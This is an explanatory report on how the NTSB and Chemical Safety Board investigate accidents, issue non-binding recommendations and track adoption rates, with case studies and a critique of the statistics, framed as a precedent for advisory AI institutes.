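# Safety Agencies That Can Only Recommend: The NTSB and Chemical Safety Board as Precedents for Advisory AI Institutes

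## How a safety agency without enforcement powers works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) are US federal agencies that investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The NTSB covers aviation, railroads, highways, waterways, pipelines and, since 2022, commercial space flight. The CSB covers accidental releases of hazardous chemicals, for example at refineries.

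The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board can only make recommendations. They cannot write safety rules for an industry, fine a company for rejecting their advice, or order an airline or a refinery to stop operating. Those powers belong to regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates aviation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulate chemical plants. The two investigating agencies often address their recommendations to regulators, but recipients can also include manufacturers, states, unions and trade associations.

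### Why Congress created them

Congress gave the Department of Commerce the job of investigating air crashes in 1926, and in 1940 the job passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB as an independent agency inside it. A staff memo in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022) explains that one organization with a clear mission was expected to do more for safety than separate agencies for air, rail and road.

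In 1974 Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. The department regulates much of the transport system and operates parts of it, so an accident investigation may expose a fault in the department's own work. The NTSB quotes the reasoning from 1974 that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

The Alaska Airlines flight 1282 accident illustrates the worry about having accident investigators work for the Secretary of Transportation. In January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Four bolts that should have held the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing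 factor. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so investigators working for the Secretary would have been criticizing their own department.

Several provisions protect the NTSB's independence. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB must send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may demand to approve its testimony first. The Secretary of Transportation takes part in aircraft investigations when the department's duties require it, but may not help determine the cause.

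Congress created the CSB in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which also gave the EPA authority to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. The drafters doubted that the EPA would use this authority if doing so were entirely optional. They considered specifying the devices, hazards and deadlines in the statute, but thought that so much detail might do harm at such an early stage. They chose instead to set up an independent board of experts that could propose rules to the EPA and attach a schedule. Under the law, which the agency publishes as the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, the CSB had to recommend regulations on risk management plans within two years. The EPA had to consider those recommendations before issuing its own regulations, which were due within three.

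Congress separated the NTSB from the regulator mainly so that the board could criticize the regulator, and it created the CSB largely to push a regulator into acting. But the two boards have similar protections. Like the NTSB, the CSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No federal agency or court may review its reports.

### What the two agencies can compel

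Although the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board are advisory, both can compel people to provide information. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the NTSB can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas for testimony and evidence. If someone disobeys, the NTSB can sue in a federal district court, and a person who then defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt. The NTSB can also order government bodies and transport operators to answer written questions by a date it sets, once it has announced the inquiry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

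NTSB investigators may enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and they may inspect related records and facilities. These powers come from the sections that follow *Civil aircraft accident investigations* in the U.S. Code. The same sections let the NTSB alone decide how to test the evidence, who runs the test and who may watch it. This matters because the company that made a part often knows best how to test it but may also have the most to lose from the result. In 2024 Congress extended the NTSB's powers by requiring operators, manufacturers, suppliers and parent companies to hand over recorders on request, along with whatever the NTSB needs to decode them. They must also supply the design data it needs to run its own simulations of an accident.

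The CSB has similar powers. Its statute allows it to issue subpoenas, enter a site after a release that killed or seriously injured someone or did substantial property damage, take samples and inspect records. It can order anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer questions in writing. It can also use the EPA's information-gathering powers, and the law treats a CSB request to a plant's owner as if the EPA had made it, so either agency can enforce it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the CSB's authority to subpoena information about potential future releases, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB’s Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*.

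Both agencies can make a few binding rules, all of them about investigating. The NTSB writes the regulations on reporting aircraft accidents and preserving the wreckage. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to $1,000 for each day a violation lasts, and anyone who knowingly removes or hides part of a crashed aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison. Congress told the CSB to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases, and the EPA enforces it. These rules secure evidence, but they don't require an airline to maintain its aircraft differently or a refinery to redesign a heater.

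The NTSB's role in appeals is an exception to its "recommendation-only" status, because its decisions there have legal force. Pilots and mechanics can appeal to it when the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates, and mariners can appeal certain Coast Guard decisions. The NTSB received 284 aviation appeals in 2025. But it only reviews what another agency has done, and it cannot use an appeal to impose a safety recommendation.

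Other agencies hold authority over the industry. If a chemical release threatens imminent and substantial danger to health, the Clean Air Act allows the EPA administrator to seek relief in a district court. The CSB has no equivalent power. It can investigate why a plant exploded, using subpoenas if necessary, but it must persuade others to act on its findings.

### Limits on using the reports in court

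The U.S. Code also bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over matters the report describes. The CSB's statute places a similar bar on the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations.

The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits does not cover all of them. *§ 835.2 Definitions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), distinguishes two documents. The Board accident report contains the official finding of cause and cannot be used in damages suits. The factual accident report contains what the investigators found, without that finding, and litigants may use it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The federal court in western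 Washington still struck out the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

A plausible reason for the bar is that companies cooperate more readily when the agency's conclusions can't be put before a jury. The protection is only partial, because facts that a company gives investigators can still reach a courtroom through the factual reports. Both bars also cover only suits for damages, so they don't stop a regulator from acting on what the agency found.

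### One investigation, step by step

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's investigation followed its usual course, so its timeline illustrates the procedure.

When the NTSB learns of a major accident and decides to investigate, it sends a "Go Team" of specialists, who set up a command post near the site (NTSB, 2024). At the first organizational meeting, the NTSB divides the work among groups and names the outside participants. The team then meets every evening to review progress. If the event turns out to be a crime, local police or the FBI take the lead, because the NTSB does not investigate crimes.

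The NTSB brings outside organizations into its investigations through what it calls the party system. It has about 400 employees and adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, so it relies on the expertise of others. As the NTSB explains in *The Party System*, the FAA is a party by law. The NTSB can choose any other organization with useful technical knowledge, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline or the crew's union. Party members work under NTSB direction. They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

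The NTSB's party system puts a manufacturer's engineers inside the investigation of the manufacturer's own product. The NTSB's main safeguard is to control who takes part and on what terms. It excludes lawyers, insurers' representatives and anyone pursuing a claim, and the form it gives to parties describes participation as a privilege that confers no rights. A party may propose findings and recommendations, but it does so in writing and the NTSB puts them on the public record. Parties can still have some influence because they help gather the facts, and a party that shaped which facts came to light would affect the analysis without taking part in it.

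About a month after an accident, the NTSB issues a preliminary report, which contains facts from the scene but no finding of cause, as the NTSB's *Media Resources* page warns journalists. The NTSB can make recommendations before its investigation ends. On March 7, 2025, 37 days after the Potomac collision, it issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA because it had already found too little separation between a helicopter route and aircraft using one of Reagan National Airport's runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

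As the groups finish their factual reports, the NTSB places them in the investigation's public docket. In some cases it also holds an investigative hearing, which gathers facts but produces no report. Witnesses testify under oath, and the NTSB can subpoena them. Only the agency's members, its staff and the parties may ask questions, and nobody may ask about fault or legal liability. The hearing on the Potomac collision, held in the summer of 2025, ran for 33 hours over three days.

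NTSB staff then work out the sequence of events and draft the final report, which includes the probable cause, the NTSB's formal finding of why the accident happened. The finding assigns no legal liability. In a major case, the members debate the draft at a public meeting in Washington and vote on it. Parties and victims' families cannot address the members there. The meeting on the Potomac collision took place in early 2026, around the first anniversary. But the members voted on only 18 of the 1,436 reports in 2025. Office directors approved the other 1,418 under delegated authority.

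A year is quick for a case of this size. The NTSB generally aims to finish in 12 to 24 months, according to *The Investigative Process*. The 99 reports that its members approved from 2016 to 2020 took an average of 20.3 months, and railroad cases took longest, according to figures published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. During an investigation, an operator may change its practice unprompted, or a regulator may lose interest.

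The NTSB issues its recommendations with the final report or earlier. Each one names a problem and a recipient that could fix it. By the end of 2025, the NTSB had issued more than 15,700 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients. By its own count, recipients had carried out 82% of the recommendations it had closed.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) works in broadly the same order, and its recommendations can be very specific. After a fire-related incident on November 19, 2023, at Marathon Petroleum's refinery in Martinez, California, the CSB asked for changes at the refinery, in the company's corporate standards and in an industry document on gas-fired heaters. It wanted the industry document to use "shall" for certain safeguards, because "should" would have left them optional.

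### The duty to respond

US law requires certain recipients of a recommendation to reply in writing by a deadline, but they may reject the recommendation.

Section 1135 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation, stating whether the department will move to adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The reply must include a proposed timetable for whatever the department accepts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB must publish the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on recommendations about airline operations, listing those the department refused and those it accepted but has not finished carrying out, and explaining any missed deadlines.

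The EPA's head and the Secretary of Labor have 180 days to answer the CSB, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB. Under the CSB's statute, they must answer a narrower question, whether they will start a rulemaking or issue orders. (In a rulemaking, a US regulator proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues the final version.) The Secretary of Transportation proposes a timetable to the NTSB, but the CSB can include one in its recommendation. The EPA or the Labor Department must then give reasons for departing from it.

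A Secretary who refuses every recommendation on time and with reasons has obeyed the law. Neither provision sets a penalty for a late reply. The duty to reply is backed by pressure from Congress, which has applied it from time to time. In a 2002 law, Congress told the Transportation Secretary and the pipeline regulators to "fully comply" with section 1135, which already bound the Secretary. A year later, it demanded regular updates on open recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railroad crossings and medical certificates for commercial drivers. If the first update came more than 30 days late, the NTSB was to notify the responsible committees in both houses.

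Section 1135 requires a response only from the Secretary of Transportation, and the CSB's statute requires one only from the EPA administrator and the Secretary of Labor. The many other recipients, including manufacturers, state governments, unions and standards bodies, can leave a recommendation unanswered.

### Status and closure

The NTSB tracks each recommendation by giving it a status, a grade that depends on what the recipient has said and done. The main ones, as the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them, are these:

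| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and has no answer yet. |
| Open, Response Received | The recipient has answered, and the members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation. |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans action that would satisfy the recommendation. |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the NTSB wants it to think again. |
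| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked. |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the same objective in another way. |
| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the NTSB asked. |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient refuses, and the NTSB sees no use in further argument. A missed deadline can also lead here. |
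| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that the recommendation was mistaken, unnecessary or wrongly addressed. |
| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced this one. |

A separate closed status applies when a recipient never replies, and another applies when later events make a recommendation irrelevant, such as a company going out of business.

The NTSB may close a recommendation because the recipient complied, because the recipient persuaded it to reconsider, or because it gave up, so "Closed" does not always mean that the work was done. The "Closed, Reconsidered" category is useful because it shows that the correspondence can change the NTSB's mind as well as the recipient's. For example, an airline may know that a proposed fix would create a new hazard, and the NTSB can accept that without recording a failure by the airline. The status of an open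 recommendation is also unclear without its full label, since the recipient may not have replied yet or may be halfway through the work.

The NTSB grades the responses to its own recommendations. The Chemical Safety Board does the same on a similar scale with slightly different labels, and its members must vote to close a recommendation. One recommendation it closed as acceptable asked the EPA to require refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in one type of processing unit to study safer technologies, and to repeat the study every five years. That required a change in federal regulations, but it has the same label as recommendations that required a change only to one company's procedures.

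### A simple success: the DHC-3 Otter

On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter, a small seaplane, crashed into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* traces the crash to a missing lock ring in the tail. The ring should have stopped a clamp nut from turning. That nut held together the actuator that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the surface that helps the pilot raise or lower the nose. Without the ring, the nut unscrewed in flight and the actuator came apart. The airplane pitched nose-down, and the pilot could no longer control it.

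The investigators also found weaknesses in the maintenance instructions that could let such an error go unnoticed. The NTSB addressed recommendations to the FAA, to the Canadian regulator Transport Canada and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Aircraft of Canada. Three of them led to action by the manufacturer:

- **A-23-6** concerned the inspection of the lock ring. De Havilland Canada changed the maintenance manual to make the ring a single-use part. Mechanics no longer have to judge whether an old ring is still sound, because they must fit a new one whenever they repair or dismantle the actuator.
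- **A-23-7** concerned moisture seals that some operators had added without approval. These could make the actuator harder to assemble correctly. De Havilland Canada sent a message to all DHC-3 operators explaining that the seals were not part of the approved design and asking anyone who found one to get in touch.
- **A-23-8** concerned the assembly instructions. The revised manual tells mechanics to check that the clamp nut has only one drilled hole and sits fully against its bearing, and that the top of the actuator turns freely afterwards. If the ring will not engage the nut, they are to contact the manufacturer.

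On April 15, 2026, the NTSB closed all three recommendations after judging that the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, had dealt with the problems. No US law had required the private foreign company even to reply.

These changes were relatively easy to make. The cause was specific and physical, the manufacturer could revise its manual without waiting for a regulator to complete a rulemaking, and none of the three changes required a new aircraft design. Even so, closure came more than three and a half years after the crash. The manufacturer can tell operators that a seal is unapproved, but someone still has to find and remove it, and the status does not record whether that happened. Recommendations are harder to get adopted when they ask a regulator to impose a cost on a whole industry, or ask a company to change something it would prefer to keep.

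An advisory AI institute is a government body that tests AI models and advises on their risks but cannot compel the companies that develop them to act. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are examples.

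## How many recommendations are adopted, and what the counts measure

The NTSB reports that recipients adopted 82% of its closed recommendations. The CSB's figure of 88% is the share of all its recommendations that it has closed for any reason, including refusals. Both figures, which look high for agencies that cannot make anyone comply, depend heavily on which recommendations are included in the denominator. Even a careful adoption rate would not show what recipients would have done without the advice.

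### The NTSB's 82%

The NTSB calculates the rate from the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, about 10,660 of them after action it accepted. It had issued more than 15,700 recommendations by the end of 2025 and more than 15,800 by August 2026, according to its website.

The NTSB's adoption rate has barely changed for decades. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) reports that Sweedler, a former NTSB official, found that recipients had accepted and implemented over 80% of the nearly 9,000 recommendations issued from 1967 to 1995. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) lists a rate for every year from 1988 to 2008. The lowest was 80.5% in 1988, the highest was 82.5% in 1999, and the rate never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next.

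The way the NTSB calculates the rate probably explains this. Single-year rates would vary more, so the listed figures are almost certainly cumulative, and new cases barely change a rate that covers thousands of old ones. If all 113 of the closures the NTSB graded acceptable in 2025 had been failures, the overall rate would have fallen by less than one point, from 82% to about 81%. The 82% therefore describes the agency's whole history and is a poor measure of how recipients behave now.

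The NTSB has published two sets of figures for 2025. Its annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, while its website lists 67 and 9. Both sources list 131 recommendations issued that year and count closures by recipient, so the counting rule doesn't explain the gap. The acceptable share is similar either way, at 90% or 88%. But these percentages leave out recommendations closed for other reasons, such as being replaced by newer ones, so they are not comparable with the 82%. The annual report's 113 acceptable closures are also well below the NTSB's average of 188 a year from 2021 to 2025.

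The 82% covers only closed recommendations. If the denominator is everything the NTSB has issued, the rate falls to 68% (10,660 divided by 15,700). The 68% is only illustrative, because the NTSB counts a recommendation once when it issues it, however many recipients it has, but counts a closure for each recipient. For example, after a gas explosion at a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, the NTSB addressed all 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. A recommendation to all of them counts once as issued and can count 52 times as closed.

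The NTSB's 131 recommendations in 2025 become 302 when it counts each recipient separately. If the ratio had been the same every year since 1967, 15,700 recommendations would be about 36,000 separate requests, and 10,660 acceptances would be less than 30% of them. That rate is probably much too low, since a few recommendations to all the states can inflate one year's ratio. But it shows that nobody can calculate the true rate from the published totals. For the same reason, subtracting 13,000 from 15,700 does not give the number still open.

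A second problem with putting open recommendations in the denominator is that a request sent last month counts the same as one a regulator has resisted for ten years. A better method would follow every recommendation issued in a given year until it is closed, tracking each recipient separately. The NTSB's public database contains the records needed to do this. Roggow used it to study the 187 aviation recommendations issued from 2015 to 2019, but he examined their content and the tone of the correspondence. He calls a comprehensive study of how recommendations end "overdue", the last one being Sweedler's.

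### Results by federal agency

The NTSB also reports results for the Coast Guard and for each part of the Department of Transportation. In the table, the first two columns of figures show closures during 2025, and the last shows a count at the end of the year.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
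| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
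| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The NTSB closed 36 recommendations to these federal recipients as acceptable and 7 as unacceptable, or 84% acceptable. For all other recipients, including companies, states and trade associations, it closed 77 as acceptable and 5 as unacceptable, or 94%. Their rate was higher even though most of them have no legal duty to reply. The most likely explanation is that the NTSB asks them for easier things, such as the manual changes that followed the Otter crash.

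The highway traffic agency has five acceptable closures, no unacceptable ones, and 62 open recommendations in dispute, more than any other agency in the table. Those 62 don't affect the 82% rate because the NTSB has not closed them. The NTSB decides when further argument is pointless, so it partly controls when a refusal enters its statistics. If it closed all 197 disputed recommendations as unacceptable, the overall rate would fall only to about 81%, but the effect on any one agency's record would be much larger.

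The FAA's record is worse than the overall rate suggests. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analyzed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000 in *Up in the Air*, an investigation by the broadcaster InvestigateTV and Indiana University's Arnolt Center. Of the 1,752 recommendations, 1,396 went to the FAA, and the NTSB had closed nearly 25% of those as unacceptable or superseded. Another 187 were open, about a third of them with an unacceptable response. If all 187 date from the same period, the FAA can have carried out at most about 62% of the recommendations it received, or 71% of those the NTSB has closed.

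But the 25% overstates the number of refusals because it includes superseded recommendations. The NTSB may replace a recommendation with a better one that the FAA then carries out. The FAA may also have partly adopted a recommendation that the NTSB graded unacceptable. In 2006 a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The NTSB made 11 recommendations to the FAA, which carried out most of them. In one, the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit equipment on all types of commercial aircraft to warn pilots of such a mistake. The FAA required it for airlines but not for other for-hire flights, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

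The NTSB and the FAA also apply different tests. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 of the aviation recommendations where the NTSB had graded the FAA's response unacceptable. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the FAA's rules need a cost-benefit analysis and that the NTSB doesn't have that constraint. An unacceptable grade therefore shows only that the FAA did not do what the NTSB wanted, and the FAA may still have been right.

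### What the CSB's closures contain

In November 2026 the CSB listed 1,061 recommendations, of which 932 were closed and 129 were open. The closure rate was 88%, the same as a year earlier. The CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes 902 of the 1,025 recommendations issued by September 2025 as "successfully closed" and presents the 88% rate as a performance result.

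"Successfully" is misleading here, because the CSB, like the NTSB, also closes recommendations that recipients have refused. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* page lists the categories but leaves the counts to a spreadsheet. An older page, the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, gives a full breakdown as of January 2017:

| Status in January 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable action | 501 |
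| Closed, acceptable alternative action | 8 |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | 14 |
| Closed, no longer applicable | 44 |
| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | 9 |
| Closed, unacceptable action or no response | 23 |
| Open | 189 |
| Total issued | 788 |

Recipients had carried out 523 recommendations (the first three rows combined), which is 66% of all those issued and 87% of all those closed. The rate is 96% if the denominator includes only those 523 and the 23 that the CSB closed as unacceptable. The 66% is the share of its recommendations that the CSB could show were complete at that date. The 96% leaves out every recommendation still under discussion and some refusals, because the CSB uses "reconsidered" when a recipient rejects a recommendation for reasons that the board accepts. The mismatch in the NTSB's totals is less of a concern here because the CSB's published lists generally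 give each recipient its own numbered recommendation.

Reporters can easily mistake closure for adoption. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration Tries to Slash Funding for Chemical Disaster Oversight*, published in 2025, reported that recipients had adopted 843 of 1,019 recommendations. But 843 is the total minus 128 open recommendations and 48 unacceptable closures, so it includes recommendations that no longer applied and ones the CSB had reconsidered or replaced. There were already 53 of those in January 2017, so the number adopted was probably no more than 790.

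The CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers the 156 recommendations that the board closed from October 2014 to September 2019. Recipients had implemented 71% of them, well below the 87% in the 2017 totals, which cover a longer period. Recipients did not refuse all of the other 45, because some no longer applied.

The same report allows a comparison by type of request, if the CSB used its categories consistently. Of 31 closed recommendations for federal, state or local regulations, governments had carried out 18 (58%). Recipients had carried out 28 of 34 recommendations (82%) for industry guides and consensus standards, which are technical standards written by industry or professional bodies and binding only if a law, contract or insurer adopts them. They had also carried out all four requests to publicize information and 61 of the remaining 87 recommendations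 (70%), which were mostly for changes at companies and individual sites. The numbers are small, but the lower rate for regulations is consistent with the NTSB's weaker results with federal agencies.

### Time to closure

The NTSB says that closing a recommendation "usually takes several years". The law gives some recipients a deadline for replying but none for finishing the work. Roggow cites the researcher Karanikas, who considers the lack of standard expectations about timing a serious weakness and proposes measuring the time between a recommendation's due date and its implementation. But Roggow points out that an investigating body may have no authority to set a due date.

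A recommendation that is refused can stay open as long as one that is adopted. Each NTSB recommendation's number includes the year it was issued, so the records show how long a dispute lasted. In 2025 the NTSB gave up on three recommendations to the FAA from 2019, three to the FAA from 2021, and one to the Coast Guard from 2012 about testing civilian employees for alcohol and drugs after an accident. Featherston and colleagues found 15 recommendations to the FAA that had been open for more than a decade, including one made after an airliner landed on the Hudson River in 2009.

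The CSB's cases vary even more. In November 2024 an explosion at the Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two workers. The CSB published its final report on May 27, 2026. It asked a molasses company to add information about decomposition temperatures to its safety data sheets and a trade association to alert its members to the accident. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page lists both recommendations as already closed and acceptable. It also lists two requests to the International Code Council for changes to its model fire code, one from 2003 and one from 2008. The council plans to act on them, but both are still open and so count as neither successes nor failures.

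An average time to closure would understate how long recommendations take to close, because it leaves out the slowest cases, which are still open. Adoption rates for recent recommendations also tend to be higher at first than they will be in the end, because easy requests can close within months, while the NTSB may argue with a reluctant regulator for years before recording a refusal.

### Who grades the responses

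Both agencies grade the responses to their own advice, and a high rate makes them look effective, so lenient grading is an obvious risk.

The refusals of 2025 are some evidence against it. Federal law requires the NTSB to explain its unacceptable closures for the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard, and in six of the seven cases the recipient believed it had already done enough. For example, the NTSB had asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and to stress the existing guidance on airlines in major upheaval, such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had covered the accident in a daily broadcast to employees, but the NTSB found that the broadcast predated the recommendation and did not mention the guidance. The Coast Guard said that its new policies met the 2012 recommendation, but they provided for drug tests and not alcohol tests. If the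 NTSB had taken recipients at their word, it would have counted 42 of that year's 43 federal closures as acceptable, instead of 36.

This shows that the NTSB at least sometimes rejects weak responses. To find out whether it also accepts some, someone outside the agency would have to regrade a sample of the responses it counted as successes.

Neither agency's grade guarantees that a change will last. The EPA's inspector general, who also audits the CSB, found in *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) that the board did not check whether recipients kept to recommendations after it closed them. The CSB must now follow up on a sample every five years, and it completed the first survey in fiscal year 2010.

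The CSB sent its survey on closures from 2014 to 2019 to only nine organizations, because federal paperwork rules require White House approval for a survey of ten or more. It asked about 22 recommendations. Eight organizations replied and reported that 15 of their 18 recommendations were still in effect. Chevron declined to answer about the other four, so the survey confirmed 15 of 22. One of the lapses was harmless, since the company had closed the factory where it had installed fire alarms. The results are too weak to support CSB staff's conclusion that they could generalize from them, because staff had chosen the sample for its importance and the companies were reporting on themselves.

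CSB staff left new regulations and standards out of the survey because they thought the responsible bodies were unlikely to rescind them, and they checked separately that all of these were still in force. But governments do reverse safety rules. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the first Trump administration rolled back changes to the EPA's rule on preventing chemical accidents, the Biden administration restored them and added more, and in March 2025 the EPA said it was considering revisions again.

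### What the agencies ask for

An agency can raise its adoption rate by asking for less. In 2024 the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, which are organized programs for finding and reducing risks. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation as adopted, although the bulletin did not require companies to do anything. A rule requiring those systems would also have counted as one adopted recommendation, but it would have been much harder to obtain.

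A modest recommendation that a regulator accepts may do more good than an ambitious one that it refuses. But an adoption rate gives modest and ambitious recommendations the same weight, so a change in the rate may reflect a change in what the agency asks for.

There is some evidence that the CSB's requests have varied with its leadership. *Decline in CSB Report Recommendations* (2018), by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, counted about 24 recommendations for regulations during Rafael Moure-Eraso's term as chair, which lasted four years and nine months. The six investigations that began and ended during Vanessa Sutherland's term of nearly three years produced 17 recommendations, none of them for regulations. The accidents were different, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone was trying to improve the statistics. But governments often decline to regulate,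 so a board that stops recommending regulations will probably see its adoption rate rise.

Another weakness of the CSB's closure rate as a measure of performance is that it falls whenever the board issues new recommendations. The CSB's *FY 2025 Budget Request* put the rate at 83% in early 2024, soon after the board had cleared a backlog of investigations. The board had issued 85 recommendations in fiscal year 2023. In fiscal year 2025 it issued 25 and closed 51, and the rate reached 88%. If the CSB had issued another 100 recommendations in November 2026, the rate would have dropped from 88% to 80% even if no recipient had behaved differently.

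Agencies could also raise their rates by accepting substitutes for what they requested. This can't have raised the CSB's rate much, because only 8 of the 523 successes in the 2017 figures were acceptable alternatives. Another 14 went further than the board had asked. The NTSB's overall totals don't separate acceptable alternatives from recommendations that were carried out as requested or exceeded.

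### Influence and lives saved

A recipient might have made the recommended change anyway. After a fatal accident, a company may face pressure from lawsuits, insurers, regulators and its own employees to make the same repair. Measuring the agency's influence would require an estimate of what the company would have done without the recommendation, which neither agency's adoption figures include.

The adoption rate can also miss some of an agency's influence. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 "safety actions", improvements that recipients made without waiting for a formal recommendation, and the 82% adoption rate doesn't count them. For example, after a streetcar derailment in Somerville, Massachusetts, investigators couldn't determine why the operator had been speeding, because the streetcar had no cameras. They told the Boston transit authority how useful cameras would be, and in April 2025 it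 began fitting them to every streetcar. However, the NTSB's definition of a safety action includes steps taken independently of its investigations, so the agency shouldn't be credited with all 356.

Adoption counts don't measure whether recommendations save lives. That depends on whether the change works, how widely people apply it and how likely another accident was. In its follow-up report, the CSB says the survey was not designed to determine the impact of its recommendations. To determine that, the agency would need to know how often chemical accidents happened before and after a change. Its main source of such data for the study period was a database compiled from media reports, which it describes as incomplete and often inaccurate.

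Data on accidental releases have improved since March 2020, when the CSB's reporting rule took effect. By September 2025 the CSB had received more than 555 reports, 120 of them in the last fiscal year. But the board began work in 1998, so there is no comparable record of its first 22 years.

In its budget request, the CSB argues that preventing a single catastrophe would more than repay its annual budget of $14.4 million. The arithmetic holds, since the 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery caused an estimated $750 million in losses, enough to fund the agency for 52 years. This makes the CSB reasonable to fund even if it rarely prevents a disaster, though the comparison is not evidence that it has prevented any.

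Counting deaths after a refusal can overstate how many lives the recommendation would have saved. Since 2016 the NTSB has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders, and programs to monitor the data, on charter and other on-demand flights. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat its concerns, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others. A monitoring program might have revealed dangerous flying early enough to correct it, but a recorder doesn't prevent a crash by itself, and nobody knows how many of the 19 would have lived if the FAA had agreed.

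Comparisons between industries are hard to interpret too. A study by Waycaster and colleagues, which Roggow summarizes, looked at safety improvements across transport from 2002 to 2009. Commercial aviation was among the safest ways to travel and had received far more regulatory improvements than other modes, partly because of accident investigations and the recommendations that followed. This pattern is consistent with the recommendations saving lives, but also with airlines and their regulator already being more willing than others to pay for safety.

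## Transport cases: from accident report to federal rule

The time from an accident to a binding federal requirement varies widely. In January 2024, the FAA grounded a group of Boeing 737-9s the day after one of them lost its door plug. The NTSB first asked for automatic train control in 1970, and Congress required it 38 years later.

### Routes from a finding to a change

The quickest changes need no new rule. A manufacturer can revise a manual, as De Havilland Canada did after the Otter crash. The FAA can also change its own operations. It employs most of the country's air traffic controllers, so it can order them to keep helicopters farther from airliners.

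An airworthiness directive is a binding FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. In an emergency, the FAA can issue one without first taking public comments. On January 6, 2024, when the NTSB's investigation had barely begun, the FAA issued a directive grounding 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had inspected them. Directives work well for a defect in one product but poorly for a request that all aircraft carry a new kind of equipment.

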